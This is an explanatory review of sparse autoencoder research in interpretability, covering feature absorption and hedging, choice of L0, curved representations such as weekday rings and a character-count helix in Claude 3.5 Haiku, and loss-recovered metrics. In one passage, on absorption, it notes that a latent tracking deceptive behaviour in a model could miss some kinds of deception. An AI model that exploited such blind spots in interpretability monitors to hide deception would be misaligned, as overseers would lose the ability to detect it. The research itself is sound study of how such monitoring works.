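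These groups were enough to recover the form of all eight kinds of shape without labels, even where compact capture had failed. The SAE had therefore preserved the geometry but spread it across latents. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a companion article from Goodfire, the company behind the benchmark, argues that SAEs remain useful for breaking activations down as long as people remember their limits, but that regrouping latents afterwards is unlikely to be the most efficient way to find manifolds.

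A shortage of dimensions or latents cannot explain the failures. The 48 shapes together need 126 of the 128 available dimensions, just short of superposition as Bhalla and colleagues define it. Two opposite latents for each axis, as in the four-latent clock, would use 252 of the 512 latents. However, the circles and spheres have a fixed radius, and Michaud and colleagues found that latents keep subdividing a shape under that condition. If features in language models vary in intensity, the benchmark may understate how well SAEs capture circles and spheres.

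### Why a general latent goes silent

Sparse autoencoders can also fail on linear features. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a failure that can occur with only two such features, if one implies the other. For example, a feature for the word "short" implies a feature for words that start with S.

Let f₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and f₂ the direction for "short", at right angles and both of length 1. Most S words produce the activation f₁, and "short" produces f₁ + f₂. The solution a reader would want has one latent for each direction, and both fire on "short". But the SAE can also move some of f₁ into the second latent. Let δ be the amount it moves, from 0 to 1. The decoder directions are then

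d₁ = f₁

d₂ = (f₂ + δf₁) / √(1 + δ²)

where the square root keeps d₂ at length 1. On "short", the first latent fires at 1 − δ and the second at √(1 + δ²). The reconstruction is

(1 − δ)f₁ + f₂ + δf₁ = f₁ + f₂

which is exact for every δ. Other S words still trigger only the first latent, at strength 1, so they are exact too. Only the sparsity penalty distinguishes the solutions.

| δ | "Starts with S" latent on "short" | "Short" latent on "short" | Sum |
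|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.62 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The penalty is lowest at δ = 1, where the "starts with S" latent does not fire on "short". Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed the general feature. (In their own proof, d₂ can grow longer, so the sum falls from 2 to 1, but the conclusion is the same.) Any other S word with its own latent, such as "snake", can become an exception in the same way. The penalty favours absorption for the same reason it favours tiling a circle, because the SAE can use one specialised latent instead of two at once.

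Chanin and colleagues tested this with four features in a 50-dimensional space. When the features appeared independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made feature 1 appear only alongside feature 0 and changed nothing else. This caused absorption but didn't affect the two unrelated features.

Absorption was milder under looser conditions. If the strength of the general feature varied, its latent fired at only 0.22 when both features had a strength of 1, and not at all when the general feature's strength fell to 0.75. If the specific feature appeared without the general one 5 percent of the time, the general latent fired at 0.67 when both were present. Absorption is therefore cleanest under a strict hierarchy, but a near-hierarchy is enough to distort the latents.

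Absorption also occurred in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no penalty on activation strength. When such an SAE describes two features with one latent, it can use another latent elsewhere. This helps only if the limit on active latents is too low to cover the features present. In this experiment it was, since the SAE could use an average of two latents per input, while the data contained an average of about 2.14 features per input.

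### The first-letter test

Spelling let researchers look for the same fault in a real model. They can tell from a word's first letter whether a "starts with S" latent should fire. But nobody knows for certain how the model stores this information, so Chanin and colleagues used a linear probe in place of the true feature. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled activations, and it gives a single direction for each letter.

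They prompted Gemma-2-2B with a few words and their first letters, followed by a new word, and took the activation at the new word. For each letter, they found the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's in Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. None of these SAEs classified first letters as well as the probe. SAEs with few active latents tended to have letter latents that were usually right when they fired but missed many cases, and SAEs with many active latents had the opposite problem.

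In one example, latent 6510 of an SAE on layer 3 looked like a detector for words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It failed to fire on "short", though the probe classified the word correctly. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", fired instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

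Chanin and colleagues then zeroed latents one at a time and measured how far the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to the other letters. On "short", zeroing latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. That effect was no longer significant when they first removed the probe's direction from the latent. This is good evidence that the model was getting the first letter from a latent that anyone would label "short".

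To measure how often this happens, they counted a word as absorbed if it met all of these conditions:

- The probe classified the word correctly, but none of the main latents for that letter fired.
- Removing one other latent hurt the model's answer by at least 1.0 more than removing any other.
- That latent had a cosine similarity with the probe above 0.025.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe gets right. It varied widely between letters and rose as dictionaries became wider and sparser. Every SAE tested showed some absorption, including hundreds of public ones and smaller sets trained for the study on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. The thresholds were chosen by inspecting the data, which leaves some room for judgement, but most of the choices lower the rate. The measure ignores main latents that fire weakly and cases where several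 latents share the absorbed feature. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because the model has already copied the first letter to a later token.

Absorption does not damage the reconstruction, and someone who uses all the latents together loses nothing, but it is a problem for anyone who relies on a single latent. For example, a latent for deceptive behaviour could look reliable on every example a person inspects and still miss the kinds of deception that have their own latents.

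### Merging features in a narrow dictionary

A narrower dictionary may absorb less than a wider one, but it can have a different problem. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found that an SAE with too few latents for the features in its data tends to merge correlated features, which they call hedging.

It takes one latent and two features to produce it. Suppose that f₁ appears alone on 30 percent of inputs and together with f₂ on 10 percent, always at strength 1, and that f₂ never appears alone. The SAE has a single latent, which points at an angle θ from f₁ towards f₂ and uses the same direction for encoding and decoding. The error on f₁ alone is sin²θ, and the error on f₁ + f₂ is 1 − sin 2θ, so the average error is

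0.3 sin²θ + 0.1(1 − sin 2θ)

A latent that represents f₁ correctly has θ = 0 and an average error of 0.1. The error is lowest when tan 2θ = 2/3, or θ ≈ 17°, where it is 0.07. Training will therefore tilt the latent towards f₂, and whenever f₁ appears alone, the reconstruction will contain 0.28 of f₂ even though f₂ is absent.

Chanin and colleagues plotted this case and found that a sparsity penalty did not remove the tilt. The latent fires on the same inputs whether or not it contains some of f₂. They also trained single-latent SAEs on features with weaker relationships:

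- When the features were independent, the latent was correct, though the constant vector in the decoder absorbed the average of f₂.
- When they were positively correlated, the latent included some of f₂ unless the sparsity penalty was high enough.
- When they were negatively correlated, the latent included a negative amount of f₂, and raising the penalty made no difference.

In both of the correlated cases, an SAE with two latents recovered the features. Hedging thus results from reconstruction error and a shortage of latents, whereas absorption results from sparsity and occurs when both features have latents. Hedging also requires only that the features be correlated, while absorption requires a strict hierarchy. Few pairs of concepts form a strict hierarchy, but almost all are correlated to some degree.

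Chanin and colleagues expect hedging to be the norm in language models, because even very wide dictionaries seem to miss features. To measure it, they added 64 latents to a trained SAE, trained it further, and checked whether the old decoder directions had moved more along the new ones than along random directions. If an old latent's direction had included part of a missing feature, it should lose that part once the feature has its own latent. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the effect was largest in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer and shrank with width, but was still above zero at 65,536.

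In one case, adding a single latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents produced one that responded to style sheets in web pages. As hedging predicts, the old latent that changed most along the new latent's direction was one for the HTML attribute "rel", which web pages use mainly to link style sheets.

However, the measurement cannot distinguish hedging from tiling. If ten latents are spread around a circle and training adds an eleventh, its neighbours will move apart. They move within the plane of the circle, which also contains the new latent's direction, so the measurement would indicate hedging where there was none. Some of the effect in Gemma-2-2B could therefore come from curved features.

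### What happens when L0 is wrong

An SAE with a wide enough dictionary can still mix features if too few latents may fire at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that the correct L0 is the average number of features present, and that an SAE with a lower L0 will learn the wrong directions.

In one two-feature example, the SAE has two latents, but only one can fire on each input. Feature f₁ appears alone in 40 percent of inputs, f₁ and f₂ appear together in another 40 percent, and the rest contain neither. With the correct dictionary, the SAE misses one feature whenever both are present, so its average squared error is 0.4. If the first latent instead points halfway between f₁ and f₂, it reconstructs f₁ + f₂ exactly but has a squared error of 0.5 on f₁ alone, which lowers the average to 0.2.

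Chanin and Garriga-Alonso keep the second latent fixed at f₂ in this calculation, which is enough to prove that the correct dictionary is not the best one. But f₂ never appears alone here, so that latent is unused. If it instead points along f₁ + f₂ and the first latent stays on f₁, the error drops to zero. This is the absorption solution, so a low L0 and a sparsity penalty produce the same result when one feature implies another.

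Setting L0 too low can also make latents mix features that have no hierarchy. In one experiment, five features each appeared on 40 percent of inputs, for a true L0 of 2, and feature 0 was correlated with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five perfectly. The researchers then started another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. It moved away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each picked up some of feature 0. When the correlations were negative, they picked up a negative amount. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry might acquire a meaningless negative component of Harry Potter in this way.

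They repeated the test with 50 features, about 11 of them active at a time. At an L0 of 11, the SAE found the true features. At 18, it mixed some of them but still learned many correctly. At 5, the mixing affected every latent. They compared the SAE trained at 5 with one they built by hand from the true features and restricted to the same L0. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, and the hand-built one had 4.88.

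This result is a problem for the standard way of comparing SAEs, which is to plot reconstruction error against L0 and choose the SAE with the lower curve. If L0 is below its true value, this method leads to choosing the wrong dictionary. The plots can still be useful at higher L0, but nobody knows the true L0 of a language model.

### Whether tuning and nesting repair the damage

If the fault lies in a badly chosen L0, people training SAEs could choose a better one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a guide that doesn't require knowing the true features: the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions. Latents that mix the same features will have similar directions, so the average should be lowest when L0 is right, and in their artificial data it was.

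Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. As they lowered L0, the average similarity began to rise sharply at around 200. The SAEs also performed best at roughly this L0 on a benchmark of more than 100 classification tasks, each using only a few latents. In a quick search of public SAEs, they found that an L0 below 100 is very common, and they conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse. The agreement between the two measures is encouraging, but they tested only a few layers of two small models. On the first-letter test, however, the best scores came at a lower L0, 25 to 50 in the earlier layers of Gemma-2-2B and 50 to 100 in the later ones, and the best value differed between letters.

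A single L0 may not suit every latent. At an L0 of 750, some latents in Gemma-2-2B seemed to fire too often and others too rarely. JumpReLU SAEs may handle this better because each latent has its own threshold, and in the artificial data they settled near the correct L0 over a wide range of penalties. If L0 has to change during training, starting high works better. SAEs that started at 20 and decreased to 11 learned the right features, while those that started at 2 and increased did not fully learn them.

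For straight features, the correct L0 is the average number of features active on an input. A curved feature such as a circle has no single correct L0 to tune toward, because an SAE can describe it with one active latent out of 24 or two out of four. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso studied only straight features. Their method for choosing L0 assumes that the right dictionary is the one whose directions overlap least, which would not hold for a circle tiled with latents.

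Matryoshka SAEs address absorption more directly, because a general latent in the inner dictionary must still fire on cases that a more specific latent outside it covers. But a small inner dictionary is a narrow SAE, so it is subject to hedging. Chanin and colleagues pointed out that hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder direction, while absorption subtracts it. In artificial data with one general feature and three specific ones, the two effects nearly canceled when the inner dictionary was given a quarter of the usual weight. A milder reduction improved several scores on Gemma-2-2B. Chanin and colleagues do not expect reweighting to eliminate either fault, because the right balance can differ from one latent to the next.

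### From artificial data to language models

Most of these experiments add up known features to make activations, without a language model that then uses them. A latent can therefore match a feature perfectly, but researchers can't check its role in a computation. Menon and Krueger (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, partly addressed this by training language models on text from formal grammars and then training SAEs on the models' activations. The languages were Dyck-2 (correctly nested brackets of two types), an expression language called Expr, and a simplified English. The researcher knows the rules behind every string but still has to discover how the model represents them.

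The SAEs often produced interpretable latents, though the results depended heavily on training choices. More importantly, some latents that tracked a property of the input had no causal effect on the grammar models' computation. Menon and Krueger concluded that SAE training should reward causal relevance directly, and made a preliminary attempt at this. The conference abstract of *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* also reports a scaling law that relates reconstruction error to the number of latents. The causal finding complements the "short" example from the same year, in which the latent with the obvious label did not fire and another latent had the causal effect.

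Artificial data provides its strongest evidence about causes. When Chanin and colleagues changed only whether one of their four features could occur without another, keeping each feature's frequency the same, absorption appeared. Nobody can run such a clean comparison inside a large model. But the researchers also chose how often their features occurred together, how strong they were and how many there were, so the amount of damage in artificial data is weak evidence of the amount in a language model.

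The first-letter test comes closest to measuring that amount, but it covers only 26 features in small models. Spelling is also an extreme case, because the word "short" always starts with S. Some other concepts are related just as strictly (every poodle is a dog), but many are related only loosely. For those, the experiments predict partial absorption or hedging, which the first-letter measure does not count.

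## Known curves inside real language models

The first-letter test shows how SAEs handle straight features. Most of the evidence on curved features in real models comes from concepts with an obvious order, such as dates, line lengths and colours, because researchers know in advance which values should be neighbours.

### Circles for weekdays and months

Engels and colleagues used SAEs to look for curved features. If an SAE covers a circle with many latents, as the sparsity penalty encourages, neighbouring latents will have similar decoder directions. The researchers therefore grouped latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, ran the SAE on text, and reconstructed each activation from one group at a time. They then used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions along which the reconstructions varied most, and plotted the reconstructions along pairs of those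 directions.

In GPT-2 small, three of 1,000 groups formed rings in calendar order, one each for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century. Days and months also formed rings in Mistral 7B. On a combined score for irreducibility, the GPT-2 group for days ranked 9th, months 28th and years 15th. This ranking is rough, since another way of combining the same two measures put months 105th. The rings usually lay along the second and third directions. The first direction corresponded to intensity and set the ring's radius, so the full shape was closer to a cone, as Olah's scaling rule predicts.

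A ring in a plot might play no part in what the model does, so Engels and colleagues gave models calendar questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 month questions and 29 of 49 weekday questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 125 and 31. GPT-2 answered only 10 and 8, about as many as it would get by guessing, even though it has the rings.

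They then changed the starting day inside the two stronger models. At each layer, they fitted a plane in which the activations at the day's token fell at seven evenly spaced points on a circle. They moved the activation from, say, Monday's point to Thursday's and set the rest of the activation to its average across all prompts. If the answer to "Two days from Monday is" shifts from Wednesday towards Saturday, the position on the circle is enough to determine the starting day. In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the token's whole activation with one from a Thursday prompt. In Mistral 7B, they also tried points across the plane, including some well inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended mainly on the angle.

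In one result that favours SAEs, the latents as a group located a plane that carried over between layers better than one fitted to labelled examples. Engels and colleagues repeated the intervention in layer 8 of Mistral 7B with the SAE plane. They measured success by the logit (the score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities) of the original answer minus that of the new one, so more negative is better. The fitted circle scored −2.58 and the SAE plane −2.01. When they applied the same two planes to layer 6, the fitted circle stopped working, at 0.03, while the SAE plane scored −2.32.

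### How the model adds months

Moving the starting day around the circle changes the answer, but this doesn't show that the model adds by moving around the circle. Small networks trained only on modular arithmetic do something like that, but Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B uses ordinary addition. To find the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into February.

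Their main evidence comes from patching, copying part of a model's internal state from one prompt into another. They first located a small subspace at the last token that holds the result of the calculation. When they copied its contents from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, about as reliably as it answers month questions normally. Copying in the other direction, from "six months after August" into an addition prompt, produced 14, or sometimes 114, in more than 60 percent of cases, and never a month. Sums of 9 and 21 gave different numbers, although both correspond to September.

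The timing also counts against the circle. Information about the answer appears at the last token by layer 18, but Feucht and colleagues couldn't reliably find a circle of months or days there until layers 22 to 25. At layer 18 they found other circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, on which a number's position gives its remainder when divided by the period. On the circle with period 10, for example, 4 and 14 share a position. A set of 28 MLP neurons in that layer performs much of the computation, and switching them off cut accuracy on plain addition from 95 to 24 percent.

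These findings are compatible with the earlier interventions. Engels and colleagues changed the token for the starting day, and Feucht and colleagues also found a circle there. The calendar circle can therefore supply an input to a sum that the model computes in another format. The base-10 result covers only one model and questions that involve adding, but it shows that a curve can be real and affect the answer without the model using it to do the calculation.

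### Seven points or a ring

The weekday ring also had gaps, because the activations clustered at the corners of a heptagon. To test whether the arcs between corners represented anything, Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Tuesday" and "very late on Tuesday". The activations for the early phrase lay closer to Monday and those for the late phrase closer to Wednesday, which suggested that the ring represents continuous time.

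Evidence for continuity also came from steering, which means altering a model's activations to change its output. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) worked on layer 28 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the activations for each answer to a calendar question and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. Then they replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points along either the curve between two days or the straight line between them.

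Probability passed through the intermediate days in order along the curve, but jumped between days that were not neighbours along the straight line. The straight path's outputs were on average 2.8 times further from the model's normal outputs, by one measure of distance. The same happened with months, letters of the alphabet and ages. Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backwards, searching for activations that would make the output change smoothly from one value to the next. The resulting paths followed the fitted curve more closely than a straight line did.

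However, few layers remain after layer 28, so activations there affect the output fairly directly. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, steered the same model around the weekday ring at layer 2. The output barely changed near each of the seven days and changed quickly between them. They also measured how much a small nudge at layer 2 changes the activation at layer 28. The effect was smallest at the seven days, and these regions of low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards from the ring like spokes.

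If the arcs mean something, some text should produce activations that lie on them. Gupta and colleagues tried three possibilities:

- **Time of day.** Clock times moved a day's activation by at most 6.3° around the ring, where neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "notably dusty" moved it about as far. Steering halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large step in a direction outside the ring's plane changed it by one to two hours.
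- **Uncertainty.** They used sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the two days became equally likely, the activation moved towards the centre along one day's spoke. It did not move around the ring.
- **Ordinary web text.** In 32,799 excerpts ending in a weekday, the activations for each day were widely scattered. Most of this came from the preceding text, which shifts all seven days together. After removing that shift, they found seven separate clusters.

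The text experiment is the most convincing of these, because it doesn't depend on a fitted curve. The sensitivity measurements are harder to interpret, because they rest on earlier findings that natural activations lie where small changes have little effect. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how reliable low sensitivity is as a sign of natural activations. Scores for the weekday names also account for much of the staircase, though not all of it. And seven points are especially likely to appear for a concept with seven values, so the result may not extend to ages or colours.

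The difference between points and a ring matters for SAEs because seven isolated points are a mixture under the definition that Engels and colleagues proposed. Seven latents, one for each day, would describe the points exactly, leaving out only the order of the days. The days of the week, the standard example of a curved feature, are therefore weak evidence that SAEs break curves apart.

### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

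A character count is a better test because it has many values and neighbouring ones are easy to confuse. In text with a fixed line width, such as old emails or court rulings, a model has to predict where each line ends without being given the width or the number of characters in each token. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

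In the main example, lines are at most 50 characters wide, the current line has 42 characters, and the next word is "aluminum". The word takes ten characters with its space and full stop, which would bring the line to 52, so the model should start a new line. To get this right, it needs the current count, the line width, the difference between them and the length of a word it has not yet produced.

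Gurnee and colleagues rewrapped a collection of prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the line breaks with high probability. They used a crosscoder with 10 million latents and averaged each latent's activation at each character count. Ten latents rose and fell smoothly as the count increased. For example, one fired between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. The ranges widened at higher counts, and two latents were active for most counts.

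They also averaged the residual stream after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150. Six directions accounted for 95 percent of the variance among these 150 averages. Within that six-dimensional subspace, the averages formed a twisting curve that looked like a helix along the first three directions. When they rebuilt the activations from the ten latents alone, the averages followed nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the latents' directions.

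This is tiling in Bhalla and colleagues' terms, since ten latents together cover a six-dimensional curve and only a few fire at any point. The tiling is orderly because each latent covers one stretch of the curve and overlaps with its neighbours.

### Why a straight-line probe misleads

A linear probe alone would have missed the curve. Using a single direction in the residual stream, it accounts for 98.5 percent of the variation in the count (R² = 0.985), which looks like strong evidence that the model represents the count along a straight line.

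But a helix also has a direction like that. Someone climbing a spiral staircase moves mostly around the centre but also rises steadily, so their height gives their position. The probe shows that some direction tracks the count, but not that the other directions are irrelevant or that the model uses this one. If counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, 0.985 would still leave a typical error of about five characters, enough to get many line breaks wrong.

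Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why a curve suits the task. First, a curve gives better resolution. If the 150 counts lay along a ray at equal steps from zero, the last would be 150 times as far out as the first, but transformers repeatedly rescale their activations, which removes most differences in length. Points on a curve can all have similar lengths and still be far enough apart to distinguish. Second, a model can rotate a curve, which the task later requires.

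The curve also ripples. The cosine similarity between the averages for two counts is high for neighbours, negative for counts further apart, and positive again beyond that. Gurnee and colleagues call this ringing and explain it as the result of squeezing many points into few dimensions. Imagine an ideal code in which 150 points lie around a loop, each similar to its close neighbours and unrelated to all the others. This is easy in 150 dimensions. The best approximation in five dimensions keeps only the slowest waves in the pattern of similarity. For a very narrow peak, the similarity between two points an angle θ apart becomes

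(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ) / 5

This is 1 at 0°, 0 at 72°, about −0.25 at 108°, 0 again at 144° and 0.2 at 180°. So the ripples are what remains of a sharper pattern that would need more dimensions.

By the same derivation, PCA will produce waves from almost any ordered set of averages in which similarity fades with distance, whether or not the model uses them. The helix is therefore good evidence that counts are in order and that nearby counts have similar activations, but evidence that Haiku uses the curve has to come from its weights and from interventions.

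### Rotating one curve against another

Haiku has a second curve for the line width, which appears at the newline tokens. To detect that a line is nearly full, the model has to compare this curve with the first. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that do this. An attention head, one of several units in an attention layer, multiplies the current activation and each earlier one by learned matrices. The inner product of the results determines how much information the head brings in from that earlier token.

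A version with only one circle shows how the comparison works. Put the character count i at the angle ωi and the line width k at the angle ωk, where ω is a fixed step. If the head's matrices rotate the counts forward by ωε, the inner product is

cos(ω(i + ε − k))

which is largest when i = k − ε, just before the line is full. With ε = 5, the head would respond most strongly at 45 characters on a 50-character line and at 75 on an 80-character line. If count and width were each a single number, the inner product would be proportional to i × k. That only increases as the line gets longer, and has no peak near the end.

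The real heads do this with the six-dimensional curves, and several heads with different offsets work together. One head produces similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining, so it can't separate the two cases alone, but the combined output of three heads does. Later in the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word are represented in nearly perpendicular subspaces. A flat boundary then separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, this boundary gave an AUC of 0.91, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing.

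Three kinds of intervention support this account:

- Gurnee and colleagues removed the count subspace from one early layer. Predictions became much worse when the next token was a newline and hardly changed otherwise.
- In the "aluminum" example, they replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model started a new line.
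- They inserted "@@" into the text, which made some counting heads look there as well as at the previous newline, and disrupted the prediction. The symbol marks positions in files that record changes to code, where a count might sensibly restart. Most of the 180 pairs of characters they tried had only a moderate effect.

The first test shows that the subspace matters specifically for line breaks. The second is more precise but covers only one prompt, and because it swaps one average for another, it can't show how the model handles an uncertain count. Still, the two tests and the rotation in the weights together provide much stronger evidence than exists for the arcs of the weekday ring.

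### Two descriptions and a complexity tax

Gurnee and colleagues regard the ten latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same count, both complete apart from reconstruction error. The count can be described by which latents are active and how strongly, or by a position along the curve.

The geometric description is simpler because it treats a boundary head as a single rotation, while the description in latents needs a table of how strongly each count latent interacts with each width latent. If line width also took ten latents, the table would have 100 entries for each head, and the reader would have to notice that they all follow from one rotation. Gurnee and colleagues call this needless difficulty a "complexity tax". They think the latents describe the computation accurately but split it into many pieces.

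The researchers' experience supports both sides of the argument. They first tried to study line breaking with probes and interventions alone, but made little progress because they were looking for the wrong variables. For example, they had not thought to separate the current count from the line width, nor had they expected the width to appear only at newlines. They learned what to look for from the latents. But the latents were also confusing, because dozens seemed vaguely related to newlines, and the researchers could tell them apart only after testing them on text with known line widths.

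The duality therefore depends on knowing which latents belong together. Gurnee and colleagues could pick ten latents out of 10 million because they could compare them with a known number, the character count. They describe their result as an existence proof rather than a general recipe, and expect the geometric approach to be hard to apply to concepts nobody knows how to measure.

### The counting curve in open models

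Outside researchers can't inspect Claude 3.5 Haiku, but T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeats part of the study on models that anyone can download, using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. For each model, a linear probe predicts the character count at every layer, and PCA measures how compact the average activations are at the layer where the probe does best.

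| Model | Line breaks predicted correctly | Best R² of a linear probe | Variance among averages in three directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.744 | 95.4% |

All four models have a smooth curve ordered by count. Size alone doesn't explain how well they predict line breaks. GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, predicted only 19.7 percent correctly, far below Pythia-410m, a smaller model. T-Tech attributes the gap mainly to training data. The two Pythia models are another example of how a probe can mislead. The probe reads the count slightly more easily from the smaller one, which predicts barely half as many line breaks correctly as the larger one.

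The curves are simpler than Haiku's, with three directions holding most of the variance, compared with six in Haiku. The best layer was never one of the first two. In Llama 3.1 8B, the curve makes roughly one turn over the length of a line. Lower probe scores suggest that these models count less precisely, which would require fewer ripples, but the single line width could also explain the simpler curves.

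Public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-9B contain latents much like the ones in Haiku. Many fire most strongly at a particular count, such as 62 or 69, and the peaks of the top 20 cover almost the whole line. When T-Tech projected the average activations onto the space spanned by the selected latents' directions, the curve stayed nearly intact. This shows that the directions span the curve, but a projection ignores the encoder, so the test doesn't show that the latents fire at the right strengths. The study confirms that open models have a counting curve and latents that tile it, but it leaves out the attention heads and the interventions, so the evidence about how a model uses the curve still comes from Haiku.

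### Five kinds of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B

Haiku's latents tiled one curve neatly. Bhalla and colleagues studied nine concepts in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, collecting activations mostly by inserting values into a fixed sentence such as "They are 40 years old." They trained five types of SAE on 500 million tokens: ordinary SAEs with an L1 penalty, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and the main analysis used only SAEs that explained more than 85 percent of the variance.

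Bhalla and colleagues then applied the restricted R² test from their synthetic benchmark, which measures how well a small group of latents by itself reconstructs a shape. If an SAE captured a circle compactly, the score should level off after two to four latents. Averaged over all shapes and SAE types, the score levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the dimension of the shapes. They conclude that the SAEs are in the dilution regime, where many partly redundant latents share each shape.

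The plateau is good evidence against compact capture, but its exact position is less informative. The test chooses latents by their decoder directions, so it can select one that points the right way but seldom fires, which increases the number needed. The average also hides differences between shapes. In addition, the weekday prompts vary the time of day as well as the day. In the same model, Gupta and colleagues found that clock time lies almost entirely outside the weekday plane, so some of the extra latents may describe the time, which is a separate feature rather than a fragment of the circle.

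Bhalla and colleagues plotted how the ten most relevant latents in each SAE responded to 199 calendar years, which form a helix in the activations. The latents responded smoothly to limited ranges of years, and several covered the same range. In most SAEs, some latents fired on years ending in the same digit, while others tracked the decade.

A latent that fires for 1914, 1924 and 1934 may reflect real structure in the model, even though it doesn't cover one stretch of a curve. Feucht and colleagues found that the same model represents sums on a circle with period 10 at layer 18, right before the layer these SAEs describe. Combining a last-digit latent with a decade latent is also a sensible way to specify a year. The SAE may therefore have separated two features that the model itself keeps separate, rather than breaking up a single curve.

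For weekdays, each latent tended to respond most strongly to one day. The borders between the latents' regions had the shapes Hindupur and colleagues had derived from the encoders. TopK latents divided the space by angle, while latents trained with an L1 penalty divided it with flat boundaries.

Bhalla and colleagues also tested whether the curves affect the model's output. They moved the activation for a sentence about the temperature step by step from cold values to hot ones, through the average activation for each range. The probabilities of words such as "freezing", "chilly", "warm" and "burning" changed smoothly and in order. Colours gave similar results. This shows that the model responds to positions along the shapes. However, the steering used the model's activations directly, without any SAE latents, so the experiment did not test how well SAEs represent the shapes.

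### Chosen examples and scattered latents

Researchers chose nearly all of these shapes because they expected to find them. Bhalla and colleagues selected nine concepts, which can't show how common manifolds are, although they title one section "Manifolds are Ubiquitous in LLM Representations". They expect temperature, age, formality and sentence length each to form a line, and political bias to form a one-dimensional continuum. That leaves colours, days, years and geography as the clearly non-linear cases.

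Engels and colleagues ran the broadest search among these studies, examining 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents, but found few interpretable multidimensional features. They said they did not know why they had not found more. Such features might be rare or have more than two dimensions, or the clustering might have missed them. Some evidence suggests that researchers have not thought of all such features in advance. Gurnee and colleagues came across similar curves for row and column numbers in tables, and Bhalla and colleagues found an unexpected shape for measurement uncertainty in scientific text using an automatic grouping method. These results do not show what share of a model's features are curved.

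Averages and templates can also make a shape that is faint in ordinary text look clean. If prompts differ only in the year, for example, the year will dominate the plot. The weekday study found that this effect can be large. Context scattered the points for each day by 0.65 of the ring's radius, and removing the shift that all seven days shared reduced the scatter to 0.23. The days stayed in order, so PCA had not invented the order, but the natural text didn't support the smooth curve that researchers had drawn between the averages.

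Defenders of SAEs can also point out that a good reconstruction must contain the shape, and the case studies largely support this. Engels and colleagues used a group of latents to find a plane they could intervene on, and ten latents were enough to reconstruct Haiku's counting curve. However, a high overall explained variance, such as 85 percent, doesn't guarantee that an SAE preserves the shape of any particular concept. Weekdays are a tiny part of typical text, so an SAE could reconstruct them badly with almost no effect on its score.

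Even when the shape is present, a person reading latents one at a time may not recognise it. T-Tech found that automatically generated descriptions of the latents that track position in a line were plausible but often wrong about what the latents do. Plotting the latents' activity against the character count made their role clear, but someone has to suspect that the count matters before making that plot.

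## What the reconstruction leaves out

Explained variance doesn't measure how much the missing part of an activation affects the model's output. The usual test is to replace the original activations with their reconstructions and measure how much worse the model predicts text.

### Loss recovered and lost training compute

Researchers replace the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions and let the later layers run as usual. They then look at the model's cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −ln p over many tokens, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Many papers convert the rise in loss into a percentage called loss recovered:

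1 − (loss with SAE − normal loss) / (loss with ablation − normal loss)

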